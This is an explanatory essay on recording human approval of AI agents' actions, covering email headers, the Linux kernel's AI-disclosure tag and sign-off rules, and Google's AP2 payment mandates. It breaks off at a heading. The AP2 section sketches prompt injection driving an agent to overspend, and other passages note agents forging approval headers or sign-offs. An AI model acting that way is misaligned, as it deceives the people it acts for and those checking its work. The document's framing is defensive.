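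Software can send a message automatically even when people have approved what it contains. In March 2025, the IETF's steering group announced that it had approved Resnick's text as an Internet Standard. The email announcing this, IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), carried an `Auto-Submitted` line marking it as automatic, although people had made the decision.

### How From came to do two jobs

Crocker (2021), in *Email Author Header Field*, explains how the distinction between an email's author and its sender became unclear. Omitting a redundant `Sender` line saved storage and transmission time when both were expensive, but it meant that `From` usually identified both the author and the handler of a message. This caused little trouble until receiving servers began checking `From` strictly to stop forgery.

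The checks rely on digital signatures. IETF's *Identifying Email Forwarding* (2024) describes how most senders' servers sign outgoing mail on behalf of a domain (the part of an address after the @), under a system called DKIM. The signature covers the body and a chosen list of header lines. The receiving server looks up the domain's public key and uses it to check whether the covered parts have changed. In Levine's message to the mailing list, the signatures cover the date, author, recipients and subject, among other lines, and the IETF's server recorded a pass for two domains.

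A second system, DMARC, compares the signing domain with the domain in `From`. The owner of a domain can ask other servers to reject mail that fails the comparison.

Mailing lists often add a footer or a tag in the subject line, which breaks the author's signature. The list can sign the message again, but only for its own domain, which doesn't match the author's. Many lists therefore replace the author's address with their own and change the displayed name to something like "Example User via Example List". Crocker points out that the recipient's software then treats one person's mail as coming from several authors.

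Crocker proposed an experimental `Author` field that mailing lists would have to leave unchanged. It wouldn't help Ruth's colleague, because its value has to match the `From` field as it was when the message was sent. If the agent writes from Ruth's address, `Author` will also contain Ruth's address.

Domain authentication doesn't help the colleague either. The studio's mail server automatically signs every message sent from an account on its domain. A valid signature is good evidence that the message came through that server and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. It would be just as valid on an email Ruth typed, one she approved in a hurry or one her agent sent while she was asleep.

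### The agent attribution draft

*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), by two Google engineers, proposes email header fields that would let recipients recognise mail from an AI agent and find out which people are responsible for it. The proposal is meant for cases where a misbehaving agent sends unwanted email and the recipient needs to reach someone who can stop it.

Their draft has two header lines. For Ruth's agent, they might look like this:

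```
Agent-of: ruth@studio.example
Agent-attribution: eyJvd25lciI6InJ1dGhAc3R1ZGlvLmV4YW1wbGUifQ==
```

The `Agent-of` line marks a message as sent by a computer agent. It gives one or more email addresses of the humans responsible for the agent, or a shared address for a group. Both people and programs can read it. When one agent creates another, the new agent should receive the same information.

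`Agent-attribution` is for programs only and can describe more complicated arrangements of responsibility and delegation. It contains JSON, a common text format for labelled data, encoded in base64, which turns it into plain letters and digits. The line above decodes to `{"owner":"ruth@studio.example"}`. The label "owner" is invented for this example, because the draft leaves labels to be defined in a future registry. If a message has both lines, the receiver should combine the people named in each.

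Neither line records whether a human reviewed the message. The JSON can hold almost anything, so someone could register a label for review later, but the draft describes the JSON's contents as attributes of the responsible people. `Agent-of` also depends on who sent the message, not who wrote it. The line would still belong on an email that Ruth typed herself and the agent only transmitted, but it would be missing if she copied the agent's text into a message and sent it by hand.

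A receiver that uses these lines must check that a valid DKIM signature covers them and that the domain of each responsible person's address matches the signing domain. A spammer using its own domain therefore can't credibly name Ruth. But if Ruth rented an agent that sent mail from its maker's domain, her studio address would fail the same check. The check proves much less on a webmail domain that millions of people share, because an agent there could name a stranger on the same domain unless the provider prevented it.

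Chuang and Gustafsson describe the information as "simply a claim by the sender" and leave receivers to judge what it is worth. The matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh similarly called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners. But the operator in his case, who stayed anonymous, could have left the line out or used a throwaway address.

The draft has no official standing so far. Chuang and Gustafsson dated it 19 June 2026 and submitted it for publication as an experiment, outside the IETF's standards process. It expires on 21 December 2026 unless they renew it. No second version or published criticism seems to have appeared. An employee's draft doesn't commit Google to using the fields in Gmail.

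### A military field for review

One existing email header field records review. *Message Authorizing Email Header Field* (Melnikov, 2016) describes a procedure for military organisations in which an authorised person must release certain messages before anyone may send them.

A drafter writes the message, and the mail server diverts it to the authorising user, who must inspect it. If that user agrees to release it, their mail program adds their address to a line named `MMHS-Authorizing-Users`. They can also add a review signature, which may use S/MIME. People sign with their own keys in S/MIME, so the signature can identify the reviewer, whereas DKIM would identify only a domain. Servers at the edge of the organisation check the line and any signatures before letting the message out.

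Under the procedure, a reviewer who changes a message in a way that breaks its signatures becomes its new drafter, and the mail program must then delete the earlier approvals. That is the right way to handle Ruth's case, where an agent corrects a date after she has approved the draft.

The reviewer's address in Melnikov's field doesn't show how carefully they read the message, because some of the inspection can be automatic, such as a search for forbidden keywords. The field may contain a group address where the organisation wants to hide who released the message. A malicious sender can also add the field themselves, so Melnikov tells anyone who relies on it to check the review signature too.

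Melnikov published the procedure for information, not as a standard, and ordinary mail programs are unlikely to display the field. `Auto-Submitted`, by contrast, is a standard field. In *Maintenance of the IANA Message Header Field Registries*, a review of the official lists of header fields, Gondwana (2026) recommends listing `Author` as experimental and Melnikov's field as informational. He leaves the status blank for fields based only on an expired draft, so `Agent-of` would have a weak claim to any status if its draft lapsed.

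### The reviewed-by element on web pages

Web pages have headers too. When a browser asks for a page, the server first sends a block of lines describing what follows. Abaris (2025), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, proposed adding a line named `AI-Disclosure`. On a page of Ruth's studio website, it might look like this:

```
AI-Disclosure: mode=ai-originated; reviewed-by="studio-staff"; date=@1796288400
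```

Optional elements can also name the AI model and its provider. The number after `date` is the time the AI generated the content, in seconds since the start of 1970, and works out to 3 December 2026. The proposal has no element for when anyone reviewed the content. The `reviewed-by` element can contain any text that identifies the person or team who reviewed it. Abaris doesn't define what counts as a review, so "studio-staff" could mean that three people checked every sentence or that one person looked only at the headline.

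The `mode` element has four values, which can be compared with the ways Ruth's reply to her critic might have come about.

| Mode | Meaning | How Ruth's reply could fit |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | AI had no part in creating the content or changing it substantially | She typed it herself |
| `ai-modified` | A person mainly wrote it and AI helped | The agent tidied her grammar |
| `ai-originated` | AI wrote the core, and people then reviewed, edited or significantly guided it | The agent drafted it and she approved the final text |
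| `machine-generated` | AI wrote it with little or no human involvement or review afterwards | The agent posted it and she never knew |

The last two values nearly distinguish an act that a person specifically approved from one that nobody reviewed. But because of the "or" in its definition, `ai-originated` also covers content that people guided but did not review. If Ruth had given the agent detailed instructions and never seen the result, she could defend either label. A publisher would presumably choose the one that sounds more careful.

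The line also applies to everything the server sends in one response. Search Engine Journal reported on a rival proposal to put a label inside the page. Its author objected that a news article written by a person may sit beside a summary written by AI. Ruth's forum reply has the same problem, since it shares a page with everyone else's. The forum's operator controls the server, so the operator would have to send the header, and doesn't know whether Ruth read her reply.

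Abaris presents the header as voluntary and advisory. It is easy to fake, programs should not base security decisions on it, and a missing header is not evidence either way about AI involvement. For stronger assurance, the draft points to signed records of how a file was made. A second version, Abaris (2026), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, kept the same elements and expired on 3 August 2026, apparently without a successor.

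### The declined invitation, approved and unreviewed

Ruth's agent declines a dinner invitation from her former colleague, Tom. If it sends the email from her own account in the usual way, Tom receives this header:

```
From: Ruth <ruth@studio.example>
To: Tom <tom@mail.example>
Date: Thu, 3 Dec 2026 09:14:22 +0100
Subject: Re: Dinner on Saturday
```

The header would look the same whether or not Ruth had approved the message. Even the `Date` line wouldn't help, because it gives the time at which the message was complete and ready to send, which could be when Ruth pressed "send" or when the agent finished writing.

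Now suppose that the agent has its own address and that the studio uses every suitable field, including the ones that are only proposals. If Ruth read the final text and approved it, the header could be:

```
From: Ruth <ruth@studio.example>
Sender: Studio Assistant <assistant@studio.example>
To: Tom <tom@mail.example>
Date: Thu, 3 Dec 2026 09:14:22 +0100
Subject: Re: Dinner on Saturday
Agent-of: ruth@studio.example
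Auto-Submitted: no
MMHS-Authorizing-Users: ruth@studio.example
```

If she never saw it, the header could be:

```
From: Ruth <ruth@studio.example>
Sender: Studio Assistant <assistant@studio.example>
To: Tom <tom@mail.example>
Date: Thu, 3 Dec 2026 09:14:22 +0100
Subject: Re: Dinner on Saturday
Agent-of: ruth@studio.example
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied (Ruth has not seen this message)
```

Under a stricter reading of the rules, the second `From` line would contain the agent's address, because the agent was the author. The words in brackets are a comment, which Moore allows for explaining why software sent a message automatically.

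Existing fields can therefore roughly express the difference, though each has to be used somewhat outside its intended purpose. Moore's `no` is for messages that a human originated, but the agent wrote this one and Ruth submitted it by hand. The military field is being used outside its intended setting, and its absence from the second header means little because almost no civilian email has it.

The larger weakness is that the agent can write the first header on the second email. The studio's server would sign either version, and Tom's server would record a pass. To prevent this, Ruth would need to add a review signature with a key that the agent can't use. Even then, Tom would have to look for the signature, because his mail program would probably show only "Ruth", or at most "Studio Assistant on behalf of Ruth".

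None of the fields has a value for advance approval. `auto-replied` would be correct whether Ruth had told the agent to decline every invitation in December or the agent had decided by itself that she was too busy. A delegation token could show what she had permitted, but these headers have no agreed place for one.

Honest marking also has small drawbacks. The holiday responder in Moore's example ignores any message that contains an `Auto-Submitted` field, apparently even one with the value `no`. If Tom were away and his responder worked that way, Ruth wouldn't get his out-of-office reply. Companies that filter automatic mail might discard her agent's messages, which gives senders a reason to leave the field out.

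Businesses that deal with each other regularly could do better without waiting for a new standard. Moore reserves extra values beginning with "x-" for experiments and for parties who agree to use them. Ruth and her supplier could write into their framework contract that every automatic acceptance will include a line such as this:

```
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied; x-approval=advance; x-limit=EUR5000
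```

The supplier's system could then accept a €4,000 renewal and hold one for €6,000 until someone phoned. Other companies' software could ignore the extra values. The agent would still write the line itself, so the contract should also say who pays if the stated limit is wrong.

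## Linux kernel patches: a human sign-off and a separate tag for AI help

Developers propose changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by emailing patches. Each patch contains the altered code and a description. For about twenty years, developers have ended these descriptions with standard lines about responsibility and review, called tags, such as `Signed-off-by: Jane Smith <jane@mail.example>`. Git, the system that stores the kernel's history, keeps these tags with the code permanently.

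In 2026 the project introduced a tag for AI help, simplified it over the summer and agreed in October to drop it. It kept the rule that only a human may sign off a patch.

### What the tags certify

Anyone who adds a `Signed-off-by` line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement in the kernel's guide to submitting patches. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say on what goes into it, introduced the certificate in 2004. The software company SCO had sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux, and the project wanted a record of where each contribution came from. The signer certifies at least one of these things:

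- they wrote the code, wholly or partly, and have the right to submit it under the licence shown in the file
- the code builds on earlier work, and as far as they know its open-source licence lets them submit it
- someone who made the same certification gave them the code directly, and they have not changed it.

The signer also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution, including their name, indefinitely. The guide requires a known identity, so the operator of MJ Rathbun could not have properly signed off a kernel patch while staying anonymous.

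The certificate doesn't mention review. A developer could truthfully certify the origin of code that they had never tested or read to the end.

The guide defines `Reviewed-by` in a "Reviewer's statement of oversight". The reviewer states that they carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the submitter and were satisfied with the answers. They also state that the change is, in their view, worthwhile and that they know of no problem that should keep it out of the kernel, but they don't guarantee that it works. The `reviewed-by` element proposed for web pages, by contrast, doesn't define "review".

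A patch's reviewer is normally someone other than its author. The kernel has no tag for developers to state that they have read what their own agent wrote, so the project's AI policy relies on the sign-off for that.

### How the AI policy came about

Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, first credited an AI model with `Co-developed-by`, a tag meant for human co-authors. According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, David Hildenbrand suggested a new tag such as `Assisted-by`. Developers also disagreed about how much AI help contributors should have to disclose. Levin asked whether code completion counted, and Steven Rostedt suggested requiring disclosure whenever AI creates an algorithm.

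Torvalds did not want special rules for AI. "It's just another tool, guys," he wrote in November 2025 (Brown, 2027, *Zack's Kernel News*). The following month, the project's leading developers discussed the question at their annual Maintainers Summit in Tokyo. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document these points but did not commit to enforcing them.

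Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, first proposed putting the rules in the README, the file that introduces the kernel's source code. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and also reports for LWN, worried that instructions for machines would take over a file meant for humans. Levin moved the rules to a separate document, and Corbet wrote that he would apply the patch "if nobody screams". On 6 January 2026 he announced that nobody had objected, and the policy shipped with Linux 7.0.

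Under that version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Under a softer rule on disclosure, contributions "should include" an `Assisted-by` tag naming the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools.

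The policy requires developers to review AI-written code before adding `Signed-off-by`, but it doesn't change what the tag certifies. Signers don't certify that they reviewed the code, so a reader can only infer the review by assuming they followed the policy.

Levin's README patch also included an instruction for AI assistants to read the policy before contributing. Later instructions for assistants that find bugs go further by requiring the assistant to prepare the fix without a sign-off, leave the result to a person and "never send anything itself". This is a sensible default because the project won't accept a patch until it has a sign-off, which a human must add if the agent follows its instructions, although an agent that ignores them can still add the sign-off itself.

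### Reading a patch footer

Balaji (2026), in *[PATCH] checkpatch*, proposed a small fix in April to the script that checks patches for common mistakes. The script did not recognise `Assisted-by` and complained whenever someone used it. With the email addresses shortened, his patch ended like this:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-4.6-sonnet
Acked-by: Rahul Bukte <address>
Signed-off-by: Shashank Balaji <address>
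```

The `Assisted-by` line shows which of Anthropic's Claude models helped Balaji, but not whether the model wrote the whole patch or only tidied the description.

Rahul Bukte uses `Acked-by` to indicate that he has looked at the patch and accepts it. Kernel developers treat this tag as less formal than `Reviewed-by`, so he has not made the reviewer's statement.

By signing off, Balaji certifies that he may submit the code. Because the first line discloses AI help, the policy also makes him responsible for reviewing Claude's part. Without that line, readers of the footer wouldn't know this duty applied.

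Each person who passes a patch on adds another sign-off to its footer, so the sign-offs record the patch's route as well as its origin. In July, for example, Corbet circulated a patch by Christian Brauner, another maintainer. Its footer had Brauner's sign-off, three `Reviewed-by` lines and then Corbet's sign-off.

Reviewers usually offer their tags in public replies, and the person handling the patch copies them into the footer. An outsider can therefore look for the original email in the mailing list's archive. The archive also gives some idea of how much effort a review took, though not always a clear one. Hildenbrand answered Brauner's patch with "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and a `Reviewed-by` line. The patch added two lines of documentation and removed six, so he could easily have read all of it. The same reply to a 2,000-line driver would be weaker evidence that the reviewer had read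 everything, but the tag in the permanent record would look identical.

### From model names to "LLM"

Brauner's patch concerned the AI tag. On 1 July 2026 he asked why contributors had to give so much detail about their coding assistants. Corbet recalled two reasons from the original discussions. If a court ruled that a model had infringed copyright, developers could find the code that might be affected. If a model turned out to make certain security mistakes often, they could look for those. He would not predict whether either use would matter. He also acknowledged that contributors widely ignored the rule, and counted 706 tagged changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total.

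Brauner proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, for "large language model". He argued that naming the model gave proprietary software companies "free advertising" and gave reviewers little or no useful information. Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, said the shorter tag would still signal "careful review" to anyone wanting to pay special attention to LLM-generated work.

Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the change on 22 July but was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He reported that at least one maintainer was removing `Assisted-by` tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter version would be enough to end the practice. A missing tag in the kernel's history therefore doesn't prove that the author hid the AI help, because the maintainer may have deleted a tag that the author included in the email.

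The change very probably reached the main Linux kernel tree. The documentation in one developer's tree had the new wording by September, and news reports in October described `Assisted-by: LLM` as the tag then in use.

With the shorter tag, nobody could search for code from a particular model, which ruled out both of Corbet's uses. Reviewers could still see that an LLM had helped, but several developers thought that signal too crude. Hildenbrand suggested adding what the LLM had done, with examples ranging from translating the description to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev, who develops tools for kernel maintainers, had already set up his agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

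A maintainer would most like to know which patches fall into Hildenbrand's joke category, because it would separate contributors who used AI and understood the result from those who hadn't read it. But hardly anyone would choose that category, since admitting to having no clue would probably get the patch rejected.

### Why the project dropped the tag

In July, Jeff Layton, another maintainer, proposed dropping the requirement because he thought the project was collecting flawed data for no clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied that the tag was already useful in his areas because it let him review a patch as AI-assisted work. If he suspected someone had left it out, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them".

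Vlastimil Babka had pointed out that a contributor who is asked about using AI can deny it even when the patch shows many signs of it, and the maintainer has no definite proof. Babka thought this had probably already happened in the memory-management part of the kernel, but without proof he couldn't be sure.

The Maintainers Summit in Prague settled the matter on 8 October 2026. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count for the Linux 7.3 cycle, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%, carried the tag for AI help. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used LLMs.

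These figures don't show how often developers omit the tag, because one counts patches and the other counts people. Someone who asks an LLM to explain a function may still write some patches without AI help. But if even half of the patches had AI help, about four in five of those lacked the tag. The rise from 5% to 10% is also hard to interpret, since developers could be using AI more or disclosing it more often.

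Contributors had different reasons for leaving out the tag. Some had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash against people who used LLMs. Torvalds thought many were ashamed, and he worried that a mandatory tag would discourage people from using the tools. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it. The definition of AI help was also getting harder to apply. Jori Koolstra had asked in July whether developers would have to tag Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews kernel patches. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes developers running several AI models over each patch to find errors. If authors then fix what the models find, nearly every patch has had some AI help.

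Some developers wanted to drop the tag, but Shuah Khan still found it useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed `Not-assisted-by`, and Arnd Bergmann said such a tag would help him decide whose patches to spend time on. This matters because a maintainer who explains a mistake to a newcomer hopes to train a future colleague, and gains much less by explaining it to someone who pastes the answer into a chatbot.

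Levin posted a patch removing the requirement the next day. Laurent Pinchart objected that the project still needed to set clear expectations, even if some people would ignore them. Torvalds answered that by that logic developers should also give up compilers and text editors. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes him refusing to make "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". That is a reasonable argument against a ban, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure. The low rate of tagging was a better argument against his position, and it had already changed Kroah-Hartman's mind.

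The project had not merged the removal patch by 16 October. The Linux kernel documentation published in November no longer has the section on `Assisted-by`, so the project seems to have merged the patch since.

Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, and they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. This helps reviewers decide whether to accept the code, but it is less useful to someone who finds a bug five years later and has to look for the old email, because Git doesn't automatically store the cover letter with each change.

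LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains about this loss and predicts that companies will escape the kernel's licence. It argues that American law does not protect purely AI-generated text, so nobody can enforce copyright in the kernel if nobody can tell which parts came from AI. The prediction seems exaggerated, because the kernel contains decades of code that people wrote before LLMs existed, and the owners of that code could still sue. The tag would have been little help anyway, since it never showed which lines an AI had written. The complaint about tracing bugs is stronger, although searching for a tag that most contributors left out would have missed most of the AI-assisted code.

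### What backs up a sign-off

Software can technically add a sign-off in a human's name. Git has an option that adds one automatically using the name in its settings, so an agent using that option on a developer's laptop would normally add the developer's name. The patch-checking script can detect a missing sign-off but can't identify who typed it. Some developers also sign their patches cryptographically, which would help if they kept the key where the agent couldn't use it.

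The kernel project relies mainly on reputation and on its freedom to refuse patches. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) describes guidance that lets maintainers ask for extra testing of tool-made patches, give them lower priority or reject them. Maintainers can also question the contributor about the code, much as matplotlib's maintainers do.

The penalties for deception can be severe. In 2021 Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting patches from the entire University of Minnesota after researchers there sent deliberately flawed ones under false names to test whether reviewers would catch them. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that developers then rechecked more than 400 earlier changes from the university and found the great majority sound. The ban therefore also punished colleagues who had done honest work, and volunteers spent weeks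 on the checking. The threat of a ban is most effective against people and institutions who expect to contribute again, and does little to deter someone who wants one patch accepted for their CV.

It is also easier to prove that someone used a false name than that they signed off on code they had not read. Nobody seems to have measured how often developers sign off on AI-written patches without reviewing them, and the public record would not show it. As with the robo-signed affidavits, someone would have to question the signer to find out.

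Other reviewers can still find bugs in a patch after a conscientious sign-off. In October, Torvalds posted a series of ten patches for which Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays a report that reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in a certain order. Torvalds had been open about using AI and knows the kernel as well as anyone, so he didn't miss the bug because of dishonesty or inexperience.

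### NetBSD's rule

It's FOSS reports that NetBSD, another free operating system, classes LLM-generated code as "tainted" in its guidelines and requires contributors to get written approval from the core developers before adding any.

This has an advantage over the kernel's rule because someone other than the contributor must decide whether to allow the AI-written code, and the written approval records that decision. On Linux, the person who vouches for having reviewed the agent's work also wants the patch accepted. But the approval may show only that the core developers were satisfied with the code's origin, since "tainted" chiefly refers to doubts about copyright.

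NetBSD's rule also depends on contributors disclosing that they used an LLM. Those who don't disclose it never have to ask for approval, and they have more reason to keep quiet than Linux contributors did, because disclosure could get their patch rejected, while on Linux it usually meant adding one line.

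## Agent payments: approving a purchase or approving its limits

When an agent places an order, an online shop can't tell whether the customer approved it, just as a Linux maintainer can't tell whether a developer or the developer's agent typed a sign-off. The shop can lose money if the customer later disputes the charge. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), under which the agent gives the shop signed records called mandates. These show whether the customer approved the exact purchase or approved limits and left the choice to the agent.

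Google released version 0.2 in April 2026. It added rules for purchases that an agent makes while the customer is away, such as buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. This version has two kinds of mandate, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. (Version 0.1 had an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate.)

### Mandates and roles

The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent sends it to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and the agent sends it to the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be closed, fixing one transaction, or open, setting only limits.

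AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- the shopping agent, which finds products and places the order
- the merchant, which checks that the agent may buy these items
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the customer's payment details and releases them for approved purchases
- the merchant's payment processor, which takes the payment
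- the trusted surface, the screen on which the customer sees and approves a mandate.

One company can play several of these roles, or even all of them.

The shopping agent normally runs on a language model, and the merchant and payment companies may use models too, but the trusted surface must not. Everyone must also check mandates with ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. These rules guard against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in a web page's text. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent this and treats every language model as a potential attacker. If a model ran the approval screen, hidden text on a shop's page might make it display €35 for a €235 purchase.

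### Approving the purchase itself

Suppose Ruth, the studio owner, asks her agent to find running shoes, and it finds a pair for €235 while she has her phone in her hand. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout that lists the shoes and the total.
2. The agent chooses one of the cards in Ruth's digital wallet.
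3. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface displays them, Ruth approves with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both. Each contains the hash of the shop's checkout, which ties them to each other and to this order.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
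6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks the mandate against the current cart and starts the payment.
7. The processor checks the token against the order. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

This is specific approval. If the shop changes the price or the size after Ruth approves, the checkout has a different hash and the mandate no longer matches it. AP2 acknowledges that a customer who is there to approve the final order could often use an ordinary online checkout instead.

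### Approving limits and leaving

Now suppose the shoes cost €280, and Ruth wants the agent to buy them if the price falls to €250 or less.

1. The agent repeats back to Ruth what it thinks she wants it to buy, and drafts two open mandates containing her limits.
2. The trusted surface displays the limits, Ruth approves with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
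3. Ruth puts her phone away.
4. Nine days later, the price drops to €235. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout.
5. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own private key.
6. The agent sends both Payment Mandates, open and closed, to the wallet, and later both Checkout Mandates to the shop.
7. The wallet and the shop check that the closed mandates stay within the limits of the open ones, and the payment goes ahead as before.

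This is advance approval. In simplified form, the limits in Ruth's open Payment Mandate would look like this, with the amounts in cents:

```
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "EUR", "min": 0, "max": 25000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "shop_17", "name": "Example Shoes" } ] },
  { "type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of open Checkout Mandate)" }
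]
```

The cap applies to the final amount, so a €245 pair with €9 delivery would exceed it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* also defines a total budget and a limit on repeat purchases, which let one signature cover many orders.

These limits have to mean the same thing to everyone who reads them, but version 0.2 doesn't define their units clearly. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. It states no unit for the budget, and its example is 1000.00. If Ruth's agent wrote 100000 to mean €1,000 and her wallet read the figure as euros, the wallet would allow a hundred times what she intended.

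AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In its sample purchase, they last an hour. Ruth's mandate would have to last for weeks, and in that time she might buy shoes elsewhere and forget about the agent. The protocol advises agent makers to let users manage their active mandates and to notify users even when the agent acts alone, but it doesn't require either.

### How the shop tells the two apart

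The shop receives a closed Checkout Mandate in both cases. The mandate has no field showing whether a human reviewed the order, so the shop has to check who signed it.

| What the shop receives | Who signed it | What Ruth approved |
|---|---|---|
| A closed mandate alone | The trusted surface | This exact order |
| A closed mandate and an open one | The agent signed the closed mandate, and the trusted surface signed the open one | Limits that this order meets |

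This improves on email headers, where Ruth's agent could write "Ruth approved this" on a message she had never seen. Here the agent can't produce the first row by itself, as long as it has no access to the trusted surface's key.

Whether it has access depends on whose key that is. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, an organisation the shop trusts, such as Ruth's bank, issues her a digital credential, and her wallet signs with it. In the other, the company that supplies the agent displays the mandate in its own app and signs with its own key. AP2's sample purchase seems to use the second arrangement. The customer sets a $200 limit for a $199 pair of shoes, and the limits are signed with a key named `agent-provider-key-1`.

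The company must keep the agent away from this key, but the shop can't check whether it does, so the shop has to decide which companies to trust. If a trusted company let its agent sign, or signed without asking anyone, its mandates would look exactly like specific approval from thousands of customers. A credential from Ruth's bank is safer in this respect because the agent's maker doesn't control it.

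The shop also can't tell how narrow Ruth's limits were. An open Checkout Mandate can list the products she would accept, and the agent discloses only the entry that matches the order. The rest appear as hashes, and the trusted surface may add decoys so that nobody can count them. This protects Ruth's privacy, but the shop would receive much the same evidence whether she had listed one pair of shoes in one size or fifty different pairs.

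### The €235 purchase and the €260 attempt

Each company checks a different part of the €235 purchase.

| Who checks | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet and, where involved, the card network | The signatures are valid, 23,500 cents is within the limit of 25,000, and the payee is on Ruth's list | It releases a payment token |
| The shop | The signatures are valid, the hash matches its latest checkout, and the shop and the shoes are on Ruth's list | It accepts the order |
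| The payment processor | The token belongs to this checkout | It takes €235 |

The price cap is in the Payment Mandate, so the shop doesn't need to see it. This helps Ruth, because a shop that knew she would pay €250 might stop discounting at €249. But a shop that processes its own payments could see the cap. By then it would be too late to raise the price of this order, but the shop could charge her more for the next one.

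The wallet receives the amount and the payee, but only a hash of the cart. It could try to discover what she bought by hashing every likely cart and comparing the results with the hash it received. AP2 prevents this by requiring randomness in the shop's signature, which is part of the hashed text.

Suppose hidden text on the shop's page makes the agent try to buy another pair for €260. The agent signs a closed Payment Mandate for 26,000 cents. The wallet compares this amount with the limit of 25,000 cents, does not release a token, and returns a signed receipt with an error.

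The agent could instead enter 23,500 cents in the Payment Mandate for the €260 order. The wallet doesn't receive the cart, so it might release a token for €235. The processor should then find that the token doesn't cover the order and refuse the payment. Even if the processor missed the shortfall, the token should limit the charge to €235.

If the wallet or the shop can't confirm that an order meets Ruth's limits, it can return the `unresolved_constraint` error, and the agent can ask her to approve the final order on the trusted surface. She could then decide the shoes are worth €260 and sign closed mandates herself. A company that doesn't recognise one of her limits must treat the order as failing it. This is the right default, because ignoring an unfamiliar limit would let the agent do something Ruth had ruled out.

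A second pair at €240 would be harder to stop. It is under the cap, and the shop would see another valid order for an acceptable pair. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing the same open mandates unless it has a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt, but the agent's own software has to enforce this. Wallets, card networks and processors may refuse the duplicate, but they don't have to. The documentation suggests keeping the agent's key inside ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing it, so that the language model can request a signature but can't sign a mandate itself.

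### Which records would settle a dispute

AP2 records a purchase in the two mandates and a receipt for each. The agent may hold all four records. The shop may hold the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, while the wallet, the card network and the processor may hold the Payment Mandate and its receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of its closed mandate, so nobody can attach it to a different order.

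| Ruth's complaint | The most useful record |
|---|---|
| "I never gave the agent permission to buy anything" | The open mandates and the signature on them |
| "It spent more than I allowed" | The cap in the open Payment Mandate and the amount in the closed one |
| "The shop sent a different pair" | The checkout that the shop signed |
| "The agent misunderstood what I wanted" | None of them |

The mandates can't settle the last complaint because they begin with the agent's version of Ruth's request. If she asked for road-running shoes and the agent listed trail shoes, every signature would be valid and every check would pass. Her conversation with the agent would show the mistake, but AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep it.

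The card network judging a dispute would have the payment records but might have to ask the shop or the agent for the Checkout Mandate. Version 0.2 has no automatic way to request it and no rules for how long anyone keeps the records. Whoever keeps them must keep the exact encoded text, because even a harmless formatting change would change the hash.

AP2 also doesn't decide who pays for a wrong purchase. Its documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer as possible payers, and leaves the decision to the payment networks, which can use the mandates as evidence. Ruth's contract with the shop is a separate matter, and the law would probably treat the order as hers whether she had signed the cart or only the limits. The mandates could still affect who bears the loss. If the wallet let through a €260 payment against a €250 cap, the records would show whose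 check had failed.

### What Ruth's signature proves

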